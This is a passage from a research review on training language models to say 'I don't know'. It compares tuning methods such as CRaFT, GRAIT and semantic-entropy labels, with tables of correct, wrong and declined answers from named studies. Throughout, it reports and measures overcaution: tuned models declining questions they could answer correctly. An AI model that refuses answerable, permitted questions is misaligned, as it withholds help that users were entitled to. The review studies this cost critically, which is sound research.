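One explanation is that tuning damages what the model knows. When Son and colleagues trained Llama on safety alone, its correct answers on TriviaQA fell by 14.6 points, its wrong answers fell by only 0.6, and its refusals rose by 15.1. If it had declined the additional questions at random, its correct answers would have fallen by about 11.5 points and its wrong answers by 3.6, so some correct answers probably became wrong ones.

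Ferrando and colleagues found that turning up the unknown-name feature in Gemma weakened the parts of the model that fetch facts about a name. Stronger activation of this feature could therefore both trigger a refusal and make the answer harder to retrieve.

A forced-answer test would help separate the two. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) reports that most models rarely refuse when a second prompt tells them to answer the questions they declined. Son and colleagues give only totals, which don't show how many declined questions their tuned models could still have answered.

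Tuning may also change a model's wording more than its willingness to answer. Son and colleagues counted refusals in the steering tests by searching for phrases such as "unfortunately", and their shared direction makes apologetic words more likely. The direction is strongest in the early and middle layers, which is some evidence that it does more than select an opening phrase. But *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions about images, found that training can push refusals close to 100% while some responses both refuse and attempt an answer.

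*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives another explanation for the spread, based on safety training. Harmless requests that a model rejected had activations closer to those for the innocent wording of harmful training examples than harmless requests it accepted. If something similar happens with "I don't know", resemblance to particular training questions would explain needless refusals without a general bias. The evidence is correlational, like the overlap that Zhu and colleagues found.

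Whether a model trained to decline does so can also depend entirely on the prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When no test prompt included the instruction, the model got none of the unanswerable questions right.

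## Does abstention learned on trivia spread to other subjects and tasks?

Researchers often teach abstention with trivia because trivia questions are plentiful and easy to grade, but people ask chatbots about many other things. In published experiments, some models trained this way also abstain on questions they can answer, some stop abstaining when the subject changes, and some abstain only when the prompt allows it.

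### Unfamiliar question sets

Zhu and colleagues tested their tuned models on question sets not used in training. They used Natural Questions for the models tuned on TriviaQA, and ARC, a multiple-choice set of school science questions, for the models tuned on MMLU. Each cell gives the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined, and the score is the Truthful Helpfulness Score in points.

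| Model and condition | Natural Questions | Score | ARC | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, plain prompt | 29.3 / 70.7 / 0 | 0 | 53.9 / 46.0 / 0.1 | 0 |
| Llama 2, "I don't know" allowed | 20.8 / 38.6 / 40.6 | 4.8 | 44.4 / 35.7 / 19.9 | 2.6 |
| Llama 2, ordinary tuning | 18.3 / 50.2 / 31.5 | −2.5 | 54.5 / 45.5 / 0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 2, refusal-aware tuning | 16.2 / 27.6 / 56.2 | 4.7 | 55.8 / 38.1 / 6.1 | 11.1 |
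| Llama 3, plain prompt | 40.3 / 59.7 / 0 | 0 | 80.6 / 19.5 / 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3, "I don't know" allowed | 31.1 / 38.6 / 30.3 | 5.0 | 65.3 / 14.4 / 20.3 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3, ordinary tuning | 21.0 / 48.5 / 30.5 | −11.7 | 80.3 / 19.7 / 0 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3, refusal-aware tuning | 17.2 / 25.6 / 57.2 | −0.1 | 79.4 / 16.2 / 4.4 | 12.2 |

Refusal-aware tuning made the models decline too often on Natural Questions. After tuning, Llama 3 declined 57.2% of the questions, got 17.2% right and got 25.6% wrong, exactly the result expected if the untuned model had declined that many at random. The share of questions it answered correctly fell by 57%, compared with 32% on TriviaQA. Llama 2's fell by 45%, compared with 24%. For Llama 2, the tuning was no better than telling the untuned model that it could say "I don't know", and for Llama 3 it was worse.

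Tuning on trivia also damaged Llama 3's answers, so its results don't show that it refused at random. After ordinary tuning, which includes no refusals, the model declined about as many Natural Questions as the untuned model did when told it could (30.5% against 30.3%), but it got only 21.0% right instead of 31.1%. Even random refusals at that rate would have left about 28% right, so tuning must have turned some right answers into wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues say that ordinary tuning weakens a model's ability to decline because it forces the model to answer. That fits TriviaQA, where the model declined far less often after ordinary tuning than the untuned model did when told it could. On Natural Questions, the damage to its answers seems to matter more.

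The "I don't know" labels look much better when compared with ordinary tuning. With them, Llama 3 declined another 26.7% of the questions, which removed 22.9 points of wrong answers and only 3.8 points of right ones, so some ability to pick out unknown questions did carry over from TriviaQA. But someone choosing a method can also leave the model untuned and change the prompt, which makes prompting the fairer practical comparison.

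The results on ARC were much better. Refusal-aware tuning lowered Llama 3's share of right answers by only 1.2 points, compared with 15.3 for the prompt alone, and raised Llama 2's by 1.9. If anything, the tuned models declined to answer too rarely. Tuning removed 17% of each model's wrong answers on ARC, compared with 25% for Llama 2 and 35% for Llama 3 on MMLU.

The two experiments don't establish that abstention transfers well between exams and badly between sets of factual questions, because they also differ in other ways. Zhu and colleagues adjusted all the parameters for TriviaQA but only a small set of added parameters for MMLU, so the TriviaQA training could do more damage. Natural Questions is also harder for these models than TriviaQA, while ARC is easier than MMLU. A model should decline more often on a harder set, and a tendency to decline does less harm there because there are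 fewer right answers to lose.

Son and colleagues tuned three models with a refined version of the method and found a similar pattern in one of them. Llama's right answers fell by 31% on Natural Questions and by 18% on TriviaQA. Gemma's fell by a little over a fifth on both, and Qwen's rose slightly on Natural Questions. Before tuning, the models already declined to answer 31% to 40% of Natural Questions, so these losses are in addition to any right answers they were withholding then.

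Abstention can also fail to spread when the format changes. Yang and colleagues trained a model only on trivia, and it rarely declined MMLU questions, whether or not it knew the answers, until they added a few exam questions to its training. The model may have learned to associate refusal with the look of a trivia question rather than with its own lack of knowledge.

On much harder factual questions, reinforcement learning made models decline nearly every question. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* trained two small models on TriviaQA, mathematics and long-form questions, then tested them on SimpleQA, which was not in the training. Under the two main versions of the training, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0% and 13.0%, and its right answers fell from 2.7% to 0.7% and 1.8%. It lost between a third and three quarters of its right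 answers, though it had few to begin with. The other model, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, cut its wrong answers by almost as large a share and kept all its right ones, so the loss isn't inevitable even on questions this hard.

### Mathematics

Abstention training can lower a model's math accuracy, though it is less clear that refusals cause the drop. When Son and colleagues tuned models for missing knowledge alone, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 65.5% to 42.3% for Llama and from 62.6% to 37.5% for Qwen. Gemma's fell by only 2.3 points. Llama and Qwen improved slightly on MMLU after the same training, so they hadn't become worse at everything.

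The accuracy figures don't separate refusals from wrong answers. The models may have said "I don't know" to problems they could solve, or they may have learned from short factual answers to skip the intermediate steps that word problems need.

Whatever the cause, the models seem to have kept their ability to do arithmetic. When Son and colleagues followed the knowledge tuning with safety tuning, accuracy on GSM8K rose to 66.6% for Llama and 70.1% for Qwen, both above their starting scores. The safety tuning used examples of harmless and dangerous requests, which are unlikely to have taught the models arithmetic. More likely, they restored a habit that the knowledge tuning had suppressed, either answering at all or writing out the steps.

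The reinforcement-learning paper also reports scores on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. MiMo improved by 10 to 17 points on the 2024 and 2025 problems. Qwen3-4B's scores either stayed the same or fell by up to 7.5 points, and the paper attributes the losses to training problems of lower quality than those in the model's original training. These results are a poor test of whether abstention spreads from trivia, because the training included mathematics, with a quarter of the problems made unanswerable on purpose. Training did teach the models to spot unanswerable problems. Qwen3-4B recognised 5.5% of those in the test set before training and more than 74% afterwards.

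### Long answers, supplied texts and images

The same paper argues that caution learned on short questions carries over to longer answers. On FactScore, which asks for information about people, human reviewers found that the trained Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of requests and MiMo about 20%. But those refusals may not come from the training on short questions, because the training also included long-form questions, on which a response earned the main reward only if every claim in it was supported.

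The paper's accuracy measure counts a response with no claims as correct, since it contains no unsupported ones. If the reward did the same, a refusal would have earned about 0.8 after the penalty for giving little information, while a long answer with a single unsupported claim earned zero or slightly less. The models could therefore have learned to decline questions that call for long answers directly from this reward.

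The paper tested the models on FACTS Grounding, where a model must answer from a supplied document. Researchers would expect refusals to be rarest in this setting, since the model doesn't need to remember the facts. With the version of training that also checked a summary of the model's reasoning, the document supported 93% of Qwen3-4B's claims, up from 84%, and 94% of MiMo's, up from 85%. The responses also became much shorter. Multiplying the average number of claims by the share supported gives about 3.9 supported claims per response for Qwen3-4B, down from 7.1, and 5.1 for MiMo, down from 12.1.

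The models still answered these questions, but they left out about half of the correct statements they used to make. Some of the omitted statements may have been padding, but the paper describes brevity as a way for the models to avoid errors, and their accuracy fell when they were rewarded for making more claims.

These models were also trained on supplied documents, so the experiment can't show what trivia training alone does to reading comprehension. A clean test would tune a model only on trivia, give it passages that contain the answers, and count how often it still says "I don't know". Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Son and colleagues used such passages. Both also tested only in English, which leaves open whether a model that learns to abstain in English becomes more reluctant to answer in a language it handles less well.

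The best evidence on ordinary requests, outside safety prompts, comes from models that take images. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* trained three of them on 10,000 examples to decline questions that a picture can't settle. The supervised versions refused 88% to 95% of such questions. None of the trained versions refused when asked to explain what was in 176 pictures. Their scores on MMMU, a university-level exam with images, changed by between −2.2 and +0.9 points, which is within the margin of error.

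The result is reassuring about very different tasks but is weak evidence about similar ones. A request to describe a picture is easy to tell apart from a question about something the picture doesn't show. A harder test would pair the question "What is the man holding?" with one picture where his hands are visible and another where they aren't. If the model has learned that questions of this form usually get a refusal, the over-abstention would show up only on the picture with visible hands.

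### Questions that nobody could answer

*AbstentionBench* pairs unanswerable questions with answerable ones across 20 datasets, so it can in principle detect both too many refusals and too few. The subjects include mathematics, medicine, history and moral dilemmas, and some datasets supply a passage or a whole research paper with the question. A question may be unanswerable because it omits a necessary fact, rests on a false premise or is ambiguous. It may also ask for an opinion, something nobody knows, or a fact that has changed since the model was trained.

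In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) used *AbstentionBench* to test whether abstention learned on mathematics transfers to other questions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a version of Qwen3 without chat training, to solve competition-style math problems or say "I don't know". Each prompt ended with an instruction that set the level of caution, from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. The more cautious the instruction, the larger the reward for abstaining. They then gave the model 8,220 questions from the benchmark, 3,678 of them unanswerable, in the same prompt format.

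The main measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of refusals that fall on unanswerable questions) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines). The model's average score over the 20 datasets was 0.472 at a low level of caution and 0.677 at the highest. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a chat model of the same size without this training, scored 0.590. One sentence in the prompt therefore determines whether the trained model abstains less well than an ordinary chat model or apparently better, and the effect extends well beyond mathematics.

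Part of the gain may come from declining more questions of every kind. A model that declined all 8,220 questions would have 100% recall and 44.7% precision, the share of questions that are unanswerable, for an F1 score of 0.618. That is above the chat model's average and not far below the best result of Arora and colleagues. The comparison is rough, because they averaged scores across separate datasets and this calculation pools all the questions. Still, the F1 score doesn't count answerable questions that the model answers, so it does little to penalize a model that declines too much. The share of answerable questions that the model declined at each level of caution would be more informative.

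Arora and colleagues also counted their own model as abstaining only if it gave the exact phrase it had learned, but used the benchmark's more flexible grading for the chat model. Their model therefore got no credit for pointing out a false premise in its own words.

Counting declined answerable questions would still overstate over-abstention, because the benchmark's labels, like those of Itai and colleagues, don't account for what a particular model knows. Arora and colleagues point out that their model learned to abstain on problems too hard for it, and that it loses marks for also abstaining on hard questions in the benchmark.

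Abstention learned on mathematics may transfer better than abstention learned on trivia. When the model abstains on a math problem, its written reasoning often describes a specific difficulty, such as a result that contradicts the question or a technique it can't recall. Similar difficulties can arise in any subject that involves reasoning, whereas on a trivia question the model has little to go on beyond how familiar a name seems. However, no experiment has compared the two kinds of training on the same model, and the reasons a model gives for abstaining aren't always the real ones.

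In the reinforcement-learning paper, abstention also spread to new unanswerable questions. On the unanswerable questions in Self-Aware, a dataset outside its training data, Qwen3-4B abstained 53.9% of the time before training and more than 93% afterwards. The test left out the dataset's answerable questions, so a model that declined every question would have scored 100%.

### When the permission disappears

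Nearly all these tests use a prompt that tells the model it may abstain, an instruction users rarely write. Arora and colleagues, for example, kept their instruction for *AbstentionBench*.

Without the instruction, the model in the reinforcement-learning paper got none of the unanswerable questions right, even though half of its training prompts had lacked the instruction too. It seems to have learned only to follow the instruction, although the mixed prompts should have given it a chance to learn that abstaining is acceptable in general.

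A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses that a model already sometimes produces. Untuned chat models rarely say "I don't know" unless a prompt invites it, as Cheng and colleagues found for Llama 2. The model may therefore have almost never abstained on prompts without the instruction, and so almost never been rewarded for it. On prompts with the instruction, it may have abstained often enough to learn when to do it. The paper doesn't report how often the model abstained on each kind of prompt during training, so this remains a guess.

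Supervised tuning doesn't necessarily have this limitation, because the target response contains the refusal whatever the model would have said. The image study supports this, as its supervised models declined 88% to 95% of unanswerable questions without an instruction, compared with 14% to 35% before training. Models trained on preference pairs with DPO varied far more. Without an instruction, the two InternVL models declined only 31% and 40%, while Qwen2.5-VL declined 89%.

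Over-abstention is easier to limit in a model that abstains only when instructed to. Developers can leave the instruction out for tasks where refusals do more harm than errors, and the model should lose few right answers there. The paper recommends putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer supplies before the conversation starts. Developers then control whether the model abstains, but the model will guess in any application that omits the instruction.

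The wording and position of the instruction also affect refusals, at least in the untuned image models. An instruction to decline when the picture lacks evidence raised refusal rates by 19 to 45 points. Moving it from before the question to after it lowered them by about 8 points in the two InternVL models and raised them by 15 in Qwen2.5-VL. Over all the instructions tested, the move changed whether a model answered or declined on 14% to 24% of the questions. Some of those changes cancelled out in the totals, so a model's refusal rate can stay stable even when its decision to answer or decline changes on many questions.

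### Adding safety training

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the order of abstention and refusal training matters. Son and colleagues counted refusals of harmless prompts and measured the models' general abilities after training in each order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tests for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, in that order.

| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
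|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the chat version | 62.9 / 69.0 / 71.2 | 65.5 / 62.6 / 47.6 | 63.1 / 45.3 / 68.2 | 26.5 / 13.1 / 26.3 |
| Knowledge only | 65.5 / 70.8 / 65.2 | 42.3 / 37.5 / 45.2 | 51.6 / 43.8 / 53.3 | 18.3 / 15.6 / 20.3 |
| Safety only | 57.4 / 67.5 / 56.7 | 50.3 / 71.1 / 50.9 | 48.5 / 39.5 / 45.5 | 15.1 / 14.7 / 18.6 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8 / 70.5 / 69.6 | 66.6 / 70.1 / 51.8 | 57.5 / 44.8 / 67.5 | 24.0 / 16.3 / 25.4 |
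| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6 / 61.5 / 60.3 | 35.3 / 60.2 / 45.3 | 42.2 / 41.1 / 43.6 | 9.0 / 12.5 / 12.8 |
| Both mixed together | 55.4 / 64.3 / 62.5 | 52.3 / 61.6 / 46.3 | 37.9 / 40.3 / 42.7 | 10.1 / 14.3 / 19.5 |

Training on safety first and knowledge second lowered MMLU scores by 8 to 16 points and correct answers on TriviaQA by 4 to 25 points. Training on knowledge first kept MMLU scores within 2 points of the starting model's and raised GSM8K scores. On the two sets of factual questions, the only loss of more than 3 points was Llama's 5.6-point drop on TriviaQA. Mixing the two kinds of examples in one run did worse than training on knowledge first.

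The damage was clearest in Llama. After safety and then knowledge training, it declined 81.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, and its right answers fell from 26.5% to 9.0%. Withholding the same number of the starting model's answers at random would have left about 7.1% right, so the extra refusals were only slightly better than chance. The opposite order can work well. After knowledge and then safety training, Gemma's wrong answers on Natural Questions fell from 33.9% to 15.2%, while its right answers fell by less than one percentage point.

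Neither kind of training alone explains Llama's losses. Knowledge tuning alone raised its MMLU score by 2.6 points and safety tuning alone lowered it by 5.5, but knowledge tuning after safety tuning lowered it by 16.3. Son and colleagues blame a broad suppression of responses. The safety data, which include harmless requests with proper answers, may also undo some of the caution that knowledge tuning creates, but only if safety tuning comes second.

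These results come from single runs, and Son and colleagues chose the better order using the same benchmarks that show its advantage. But that order was better for all three models, so the advantage is unlikely to be luck.

Most of the other research on abstention may have used the worse order unintentionally. Yang and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues all started with chat models already trained to refuse dangerous requests, and added the "I don't know" training last. The same is true of the "knowledge only" models in the table. If the order matters as much there, finishing with examples of the model answering ordinary requests might recover some of the right answers these models lost.

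## Do better training examples prevent it?

Better training examples help a model judge which questions to decline, but they rarely restore the correct answers lost through refusal-aware tuning. Most of the methods reduce wrong answers by making the model decline more questions. They keep supervised tuning but change which examples it uses, how researchers label them, or what the target responses contain.

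### Leaving out the doubtful examples

Zhu and colleagues built a method called CRaFT to remove the two conflicts that they blame for over-abstention: similar questions with opposite targets, and labels that go out of date during training. It works as follows:

1. Measure the untuned model's correctness and certainty on every question. Correctness is, as before, the probability of the right option or the share of right answers in ten tries. For multiple choice, certainty is the negative of the entropy over the four options, which runs from −1.39 for an even spread to 0 for complete confidence. For open questions, it is the average similarity between the ten answers, according to a separate model that compares sentences.
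2. Tune a copy of the model briefly on about 1,000 questions that it already gets right almost every time.
3. Measure correctness again and subtract the earlier figure.
4. Class a question as known if its original correctness reaches a threshold. Drop every other question unless its correctness fell in step 3.
5. Keep the known questions with the highest certainty and the remaining unknown ones with the lowest, in a ratio of one to four. Replace the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know".
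6. Tune the original model, not the copy, on the result.

Suppose the original model answers "Canberra" four times in ten when asked for the capital of Australia. CRaFT drops the question if the copy gives that answer five times in ten, but may still turn it into an "I don't know" example if the copy gives it only three times.

The formula that Zhu and colleagues print for step 3 subtracts the original model's certainty, rather than its correctness, from the copy's correctness. This must be a misprint, because for multiple choice, correctness is never below 0 and certainty is never above 0. The difference could therefore never be negative, and step 4 would drop every unknown question. Their appendix gives the sensible version, which compares accuracy before and after.

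The rule in step 4 drops any open question that the model got wrong all ten times, because a correctness of zero can't fall. If the code follows the printed rule, CRaFT discards the questions the model knows least about and trains the model to refuse questions it sometimes gets right, which are the ones most likely to produce needless refusals.

The MMLU numbers are also inconsistent. Of the 5,175 questions that started below 50%, 3,571 rose after tuning on 1,000 examples, which leaves at most 1,604 unknown questions. But a set of 5,000 examples with four refusals per answer needs 4,000. Zhu and colleagues must have used a higher threshold or a smaller set, or repeated some examples.

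### What CRaFT gains and loses

The table compares CRaFT with plain refusal-aware tuning, which labels questions by correctness alone, and with two versions of CRaFT that each use only one of its filters. Each cell gives the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined. The score is the Truthful Helpfulness Score.

| Model and training data | MMLU | Score | TriviaQA | Score |
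|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, plain | 44.5 / 39.6 / 15.9 | 11.3 | 41.3 / 18.3 / 40.4 | 19.7 |
| Llama 2, certainty filter only | 39.7 / 31.0 / 29.3 | 13.0 | 45.2 / 20.5 / 34.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 2, rising-correctness filter only | 38.4 / 32.1 / 29.5 | 11.5 | 38.5 / 15.7 / 45.8 | 20.1 |
| Llama 2, CRaFT | 43.9 / 36.4 / 19.7 | 12.5 | 38.5 / 12.9 / 48.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3, plain | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 20.4 | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 | 18.8 |
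| Llama 3, certainty filter only | 57.5 / 15.3 / 27.2 | 27.2 | 49.1 / 18.0 / 32.9 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3, rising-correctness filter only | 62.1 / 18.4 / 19.5 | 25.0 | 43.0 / 11.2 / 45.8 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3, CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 | 34.0 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 45.6 | 21.5 |

CRaFT's largest gain is for Llama 3 on MMLU, where the score rises from 20.4 to 34.0. Wrong answers fall by 12.0 points and right answers by 10.6. The score counts each wrong answer about twice because the untuned Llama 3 gets about two questions right for each one it gets wrong. If right and wrong answers counted equally, the gain would be 1.4 points instead of 13.6.

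Even so, CRaFT improves the model's judgement. If the plainly tuned Llama 3 had declined the same number of extra questions at random, its share of right answers would have fallen by about 17 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by about 6. The untuned Llama 3, when allowed to say "I don't know", declined about as often as the CRaFT model. It got 50.0% right and 17.0% wrong, so the CRaFT model gave more right answers and far fewer wrong ones.

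Some of the right answers lost in tuning may also have been lucky guesses. Corrected for blind guessing, the untuned model's accuracy was about 56%, not far above the 53.3% it reached after CRaFT tuning.

Guessing can't explain the losses on TriviaQA's open questions. Llama 3 answered 66.8% of the questions correctly before tuning, 43.5% after CRaFT and 45.4% after plain tuning. For Llama 2, the figures were 54.0%, 38.5% and 41.3%. By the same rough estimate used earlier, CRaFT made Llama 3 decline about 35% of the questions it knew and Llama 2 about 29%, compared with 32% and 24% for plain tuning.

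Zhu and colleagues also tested both models on ARC and Natural Questions. CRaFT scored higher than plain tuning in all eight comparisons but produced fewer right answers in seven. The exception was Llama 3 on Natural Questions, where right answers rose from 17.2% to 19.0%. CRaFT's score there was 0.4, hardly better than declining at random, while the prompt alone scored 5.0.

The cut-down versions help explain why. The certainty filter alone reduced over-abstention on open questions, raising right answers for both models by about four points on TriviaQA and about five on Natural Questions compared with plain tuning. It also increased wrong answers. On TriviaQA, this was a good trade for Llama 2 (3.9 more points right, 2.2 more wrong) but a poor one for Llama 3 (3.7 more right, 4.8 more wrong). On MMLU, the filter made both models decline more and get fewer questions right.

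Used alone, the rising-correctness filter lowered right answers in all eight comparisons, although it should have prevented needless refusals by removing "I don't know" examples that the model is learning to answer. This is evidence that out-of-date labels don't cause much over-abstention, but it isn't proof, because the filter may be choosing the wrong questions. Besides the problem with questions that start at zero, the brief tuning in step 2 contains no refusals, whereas four fifths of the examples in the real training are refusals. Questions that improve during the brief tuning may therefore not improve during the real training.

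Small differences in the table may be due to chance. MMLU's test set here has 1,540 questions, so a share near 45% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, enough to explain why the certainty filter alone scored slightly higher than the full method for Llama 2 on MMLU. The score also varied with the size of the brief tuning set. For Llama 3 on MMLU, it was 27.7 with 200 examples, 28.4 with 500, 34.0 with 1,000 and 31.2 with 1,629. The main results use 1,000, the highest-scoring size, so the typical gain over plain tuning is probably closer to 10 points than 13.6. On TriviaQA, the score barely changed with the number of examples.

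### Choosing examples by gradient

In *GRAIT*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) chose "I don't know" examples by their gradients. An example's gradient lists how much the loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If two examples have similar gradients, a training step on one also lowers the loss on the other. For a small step of size η on example o, the loss on example u changes by approximately −η(g_o · g_u), where g_o and g_u are the two gradients and g_o · g_u is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

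GRAIT uses this in two places. It first scores each unknown question by the product of its "I don't know" gradient and the average of these gradients over all unknown questions. A high score means that learning to decline that question also teaches the model to decline the others. GRAIT keeps the highest-scoring unknown questions, along with the known questions that the model answers correctly most often.

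GRAIT then gives more weight to examples that teach the model to decline without making it decline known questions too. It calculates the average "I don't know" gradient for known questions, multiplies the example's gradient by that average, and subtracts the product from the first score to get s. The example's weight is e^(s/0.05) divided by the average of e^(s/0.05) over the chosen examples.

Suppose two examples both score 0.10 for teaching refusals on unknown questions, but the first scores 0.02 for spreading refusals to known questions and the second scores 0.09. Their values of s are 0.08 and 0.01. If these were the only examples, their weights would be about 1.6 and 0.4, so the second would have a quarter of the first's influence.

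The table gives results for Llama 3. This time the researchers used LoRA for TriviaQA too, instead of adjusting all the parameters.

| Condition | MMLU | Score | TriviaQA | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, "I don't know" allowed | 50.0 / 17.0 / 33.0 | 15.7 | 53.9 / 20.8 / 25.3 | 12.0 |
| Plain refusal-aware tuning | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 20.4 | 56.6 / 28.3 / 15.1 | −0.5 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 | 34.0 | 57.8 / 27.7 / 14.5 | 2.0 |
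| GRAIT | 50.4 / 6.9 / 42.7 | 36.4 | 55.3 / 18.3 / 26.4 | 18.5 |
| GRAIT without gradient selection | 64.1 / 21.4 / 14.5 | 20.9 | 57.5 / 28.7 / 13.8 | −0.2 |
| GRAIT without weighting | 49.6 / 7.0 / 43.4 | 35.5 | 54.3 / 18.3 / 27.4 | 17.4 |

GRAIT did better than the prompt alone on both tests, with at least as many right answers and fewer wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it cut wrong answers by ten points compared with plain tuning and right answers by only 1.3 points, the best trade-off in the table. But it did worse than the prompt on Natural Questions, where Llama 3 got 21.9% right and 38.8% wrong with GRAIT, against 31.1% right and 38.6% wrong with the prompt alone.

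The weighting targets over-abstention and helps a little, raising the share of right answers by 0.3 to 1.7 points in all eight pairings of model and test. The selection of examples accounts for most of the method's effect, but it lowers the share of right answers in all eight pairings because the model declines to answer more often.

It is also unclear how much of this comes from the gradients. Zhu and colleagues changed how GRAIT picks the known questions for Llama 3 on MMLU. The score was 36.4 with the known questions the model gets right most often, 20.0 with random ones (about the same as plain tuning), and 12.9 with those it gets right least often. The model declined 43%, 18% and 11% of questions, respectively. So choosing the unknown questions by gradient did not improve on plain tuning unless the known questions were also very easy for the model.

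A likely explanation is that a model trained to answer only the questions it is surest of learns a strict standard for answering. Questions it gets right 60% or 70% of the time look less like the answered examples, so it declines many of them. CRaFT also keeps only the known questions with the highest certainty. Leaving borderline questions out of training removes contradictory targets but doesn't teach the model to answer them.

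This result also undermines an assumption behind GRAIT. Zhu and colleagues derive the method by assuming that the gradients for answers and refusals are almost unrelated. They checked this on Llama 2, where the average product of an answer gradient and a refusal gradient was 0.008, compared with 0.103 for two answer gradients. If the assumption held throughout training, the choice of answered examples would hardly affect how often the model declines, but that choice changed the rate fourfold. The assumption may hold for the first small training step but fail over thousands of steps.

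Zhu and colleagues conclude that training can reduce over-abstention but not eliminate it. They found that the "I don't know" examples that were better at teaching Llama models to decline unknown questions also tended to make them decline more known ones, with a correlation of 0.886. This fits the idea that tuning partly makes models more likely to decline questions in general.

The training method mattered more than the choice of examples. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 declined 41% of questions after plain refusal-aware tuning of all its parameters, but only 15% after the same tuning with LoRA. The published rates on Natural Questions are 57% and zero, respectively. CRaFT's TriviaQA score fell from 21.5 with full-parameter tuning to 2.0 with LoRA. GRAIT scored 18.5 with LoRA, about the same as plain tuning of all parameters (18.8), but it gave many more right answers.

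### Labels without an answer key

Answer keys are expensive and sometimes wrong, and a method that labels questions by the model's uncertainty doesn't need one. The entropy variant of R-Tuning already did this, but it compares exact wording, so it counts "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" as two different answers.

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, 2024) first group the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other, given the question. If p is the share of the answers in a group, semantic entropy is the sum of −p log p over all the groups. Ten differently worded sentences that all name Paris have an ordinary entropy of 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, and a semantic entropy of zero.

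If a question's semantic entropy is above a threshold, the training target is "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, the target is an answer sampled from the model with very little randomness. Tjandra and colleagues tried nine thresholds from 0.25 to 2.25 and kept the one that worked best on held-out questions.

They tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on 2,000 questions from each of several collections, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and asked for either a full sentence or a few words. They measured results by distance from a perfect model:

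distance = √((w² + (1 − c)²) ÷ 2)

Here c and w are the shares of all questions that the model gets right and wrong. A lower distance is better. A model that answers everything has a distance equal to its error rate, and one that declines everything has a distance of 0.71. In the example of 1,000 questions, training lowers the distance only from 0.400 to 0.398, because the loss of 150 right answers almost cancels out the benefit of avoiding 280 errors.

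The table gives average distances. The semantic-entropy column is for the version in which Llama 3 70B compared the answers.

| Test | Untuned | R-Tuning | Wording entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences, same collection as training | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.364 |
| A few words, same collection | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.428 |
| Full sentences, other collections | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.406 |
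| A few words, other collections | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.473 |

In Tjandra and colleagues' results, semantic entropy reduced the distance by 4% to 10% compared with the untuned model. They report a reduction in hallucination rates of up to 30.1%, but that figure is the fall in distance from 0.521 with wording entropy, the weakest method in the table, to 0.364 with semantic entropy. Wording entropy does badly on full sentences because ten sentences rarely match word for word, so it treats questions the model can answer as uncertain.

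That is a modest gain, but it beats R-Tuning, which used an answer key and did worse than the untuned model on three of the four tests. If the untuned model answered nearly everything, tuning can reduce the distance only by removing more wrong answers than right ones. But the untuned model was wrong about half the time on the short-answer tests, so even random refusals would have removed nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. The averages don't show how many questions the tuned models declined despite knowing the answer.

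Results at different thresholds are more informative. When answering in full sentences on unfamiliar datasets, models tuned on semantic entropy gave fewer wrong answers for the same number of right ones across the thresholds. With short answers, no method was consistently better, probably because short answers vary less in wording. Semantic entropy labels, like those in the R-Tuning variant, count a consistently wrong answer as certain, so training reinforces the mistake.

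### Tracing abstention to single examples

All these methods build a special training set, whereas Luo and colleagues started from 64,000 ordinary instruction examples. They collected 300 questions that a model should decline and used influence functions to estimate how much each training example raises or lowers the probability of declining them. The calculation resembles GRAIT's, with a correction for the curvature of the loss. They ranked the examples by this estimate, changed the 1,600 at either end in one way at a time, and retrained the model from scratch on the instruction data.

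Only rewriting the responses reliably changed how often the models declined. One example that seemed to discourage abstention asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response confidently compared them. Luo and colleagues replaced such responses with one of 80 stock abstentions, or with a stock statement of willingness to help when they wanted the model to decline less. Examples ranked and chosen with a 1-billion-parameter model also generally worked better than random ones in three larger models, so the method could require much less computation.

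When Luo and colleagues rewrote the training examples that seemed to discourage abstention, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 declined 63.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 46.9%. But the share of its refusals that fell on unanswerable questions dropped from 77.0% to 67.7%. Together with the published accuracy, these figures imply that it also declined about 24% of answerable questions, up from about 11%. Overall accuracy stayed at 70% because the gains on unanswerable questions offset the losses on answerable ones.

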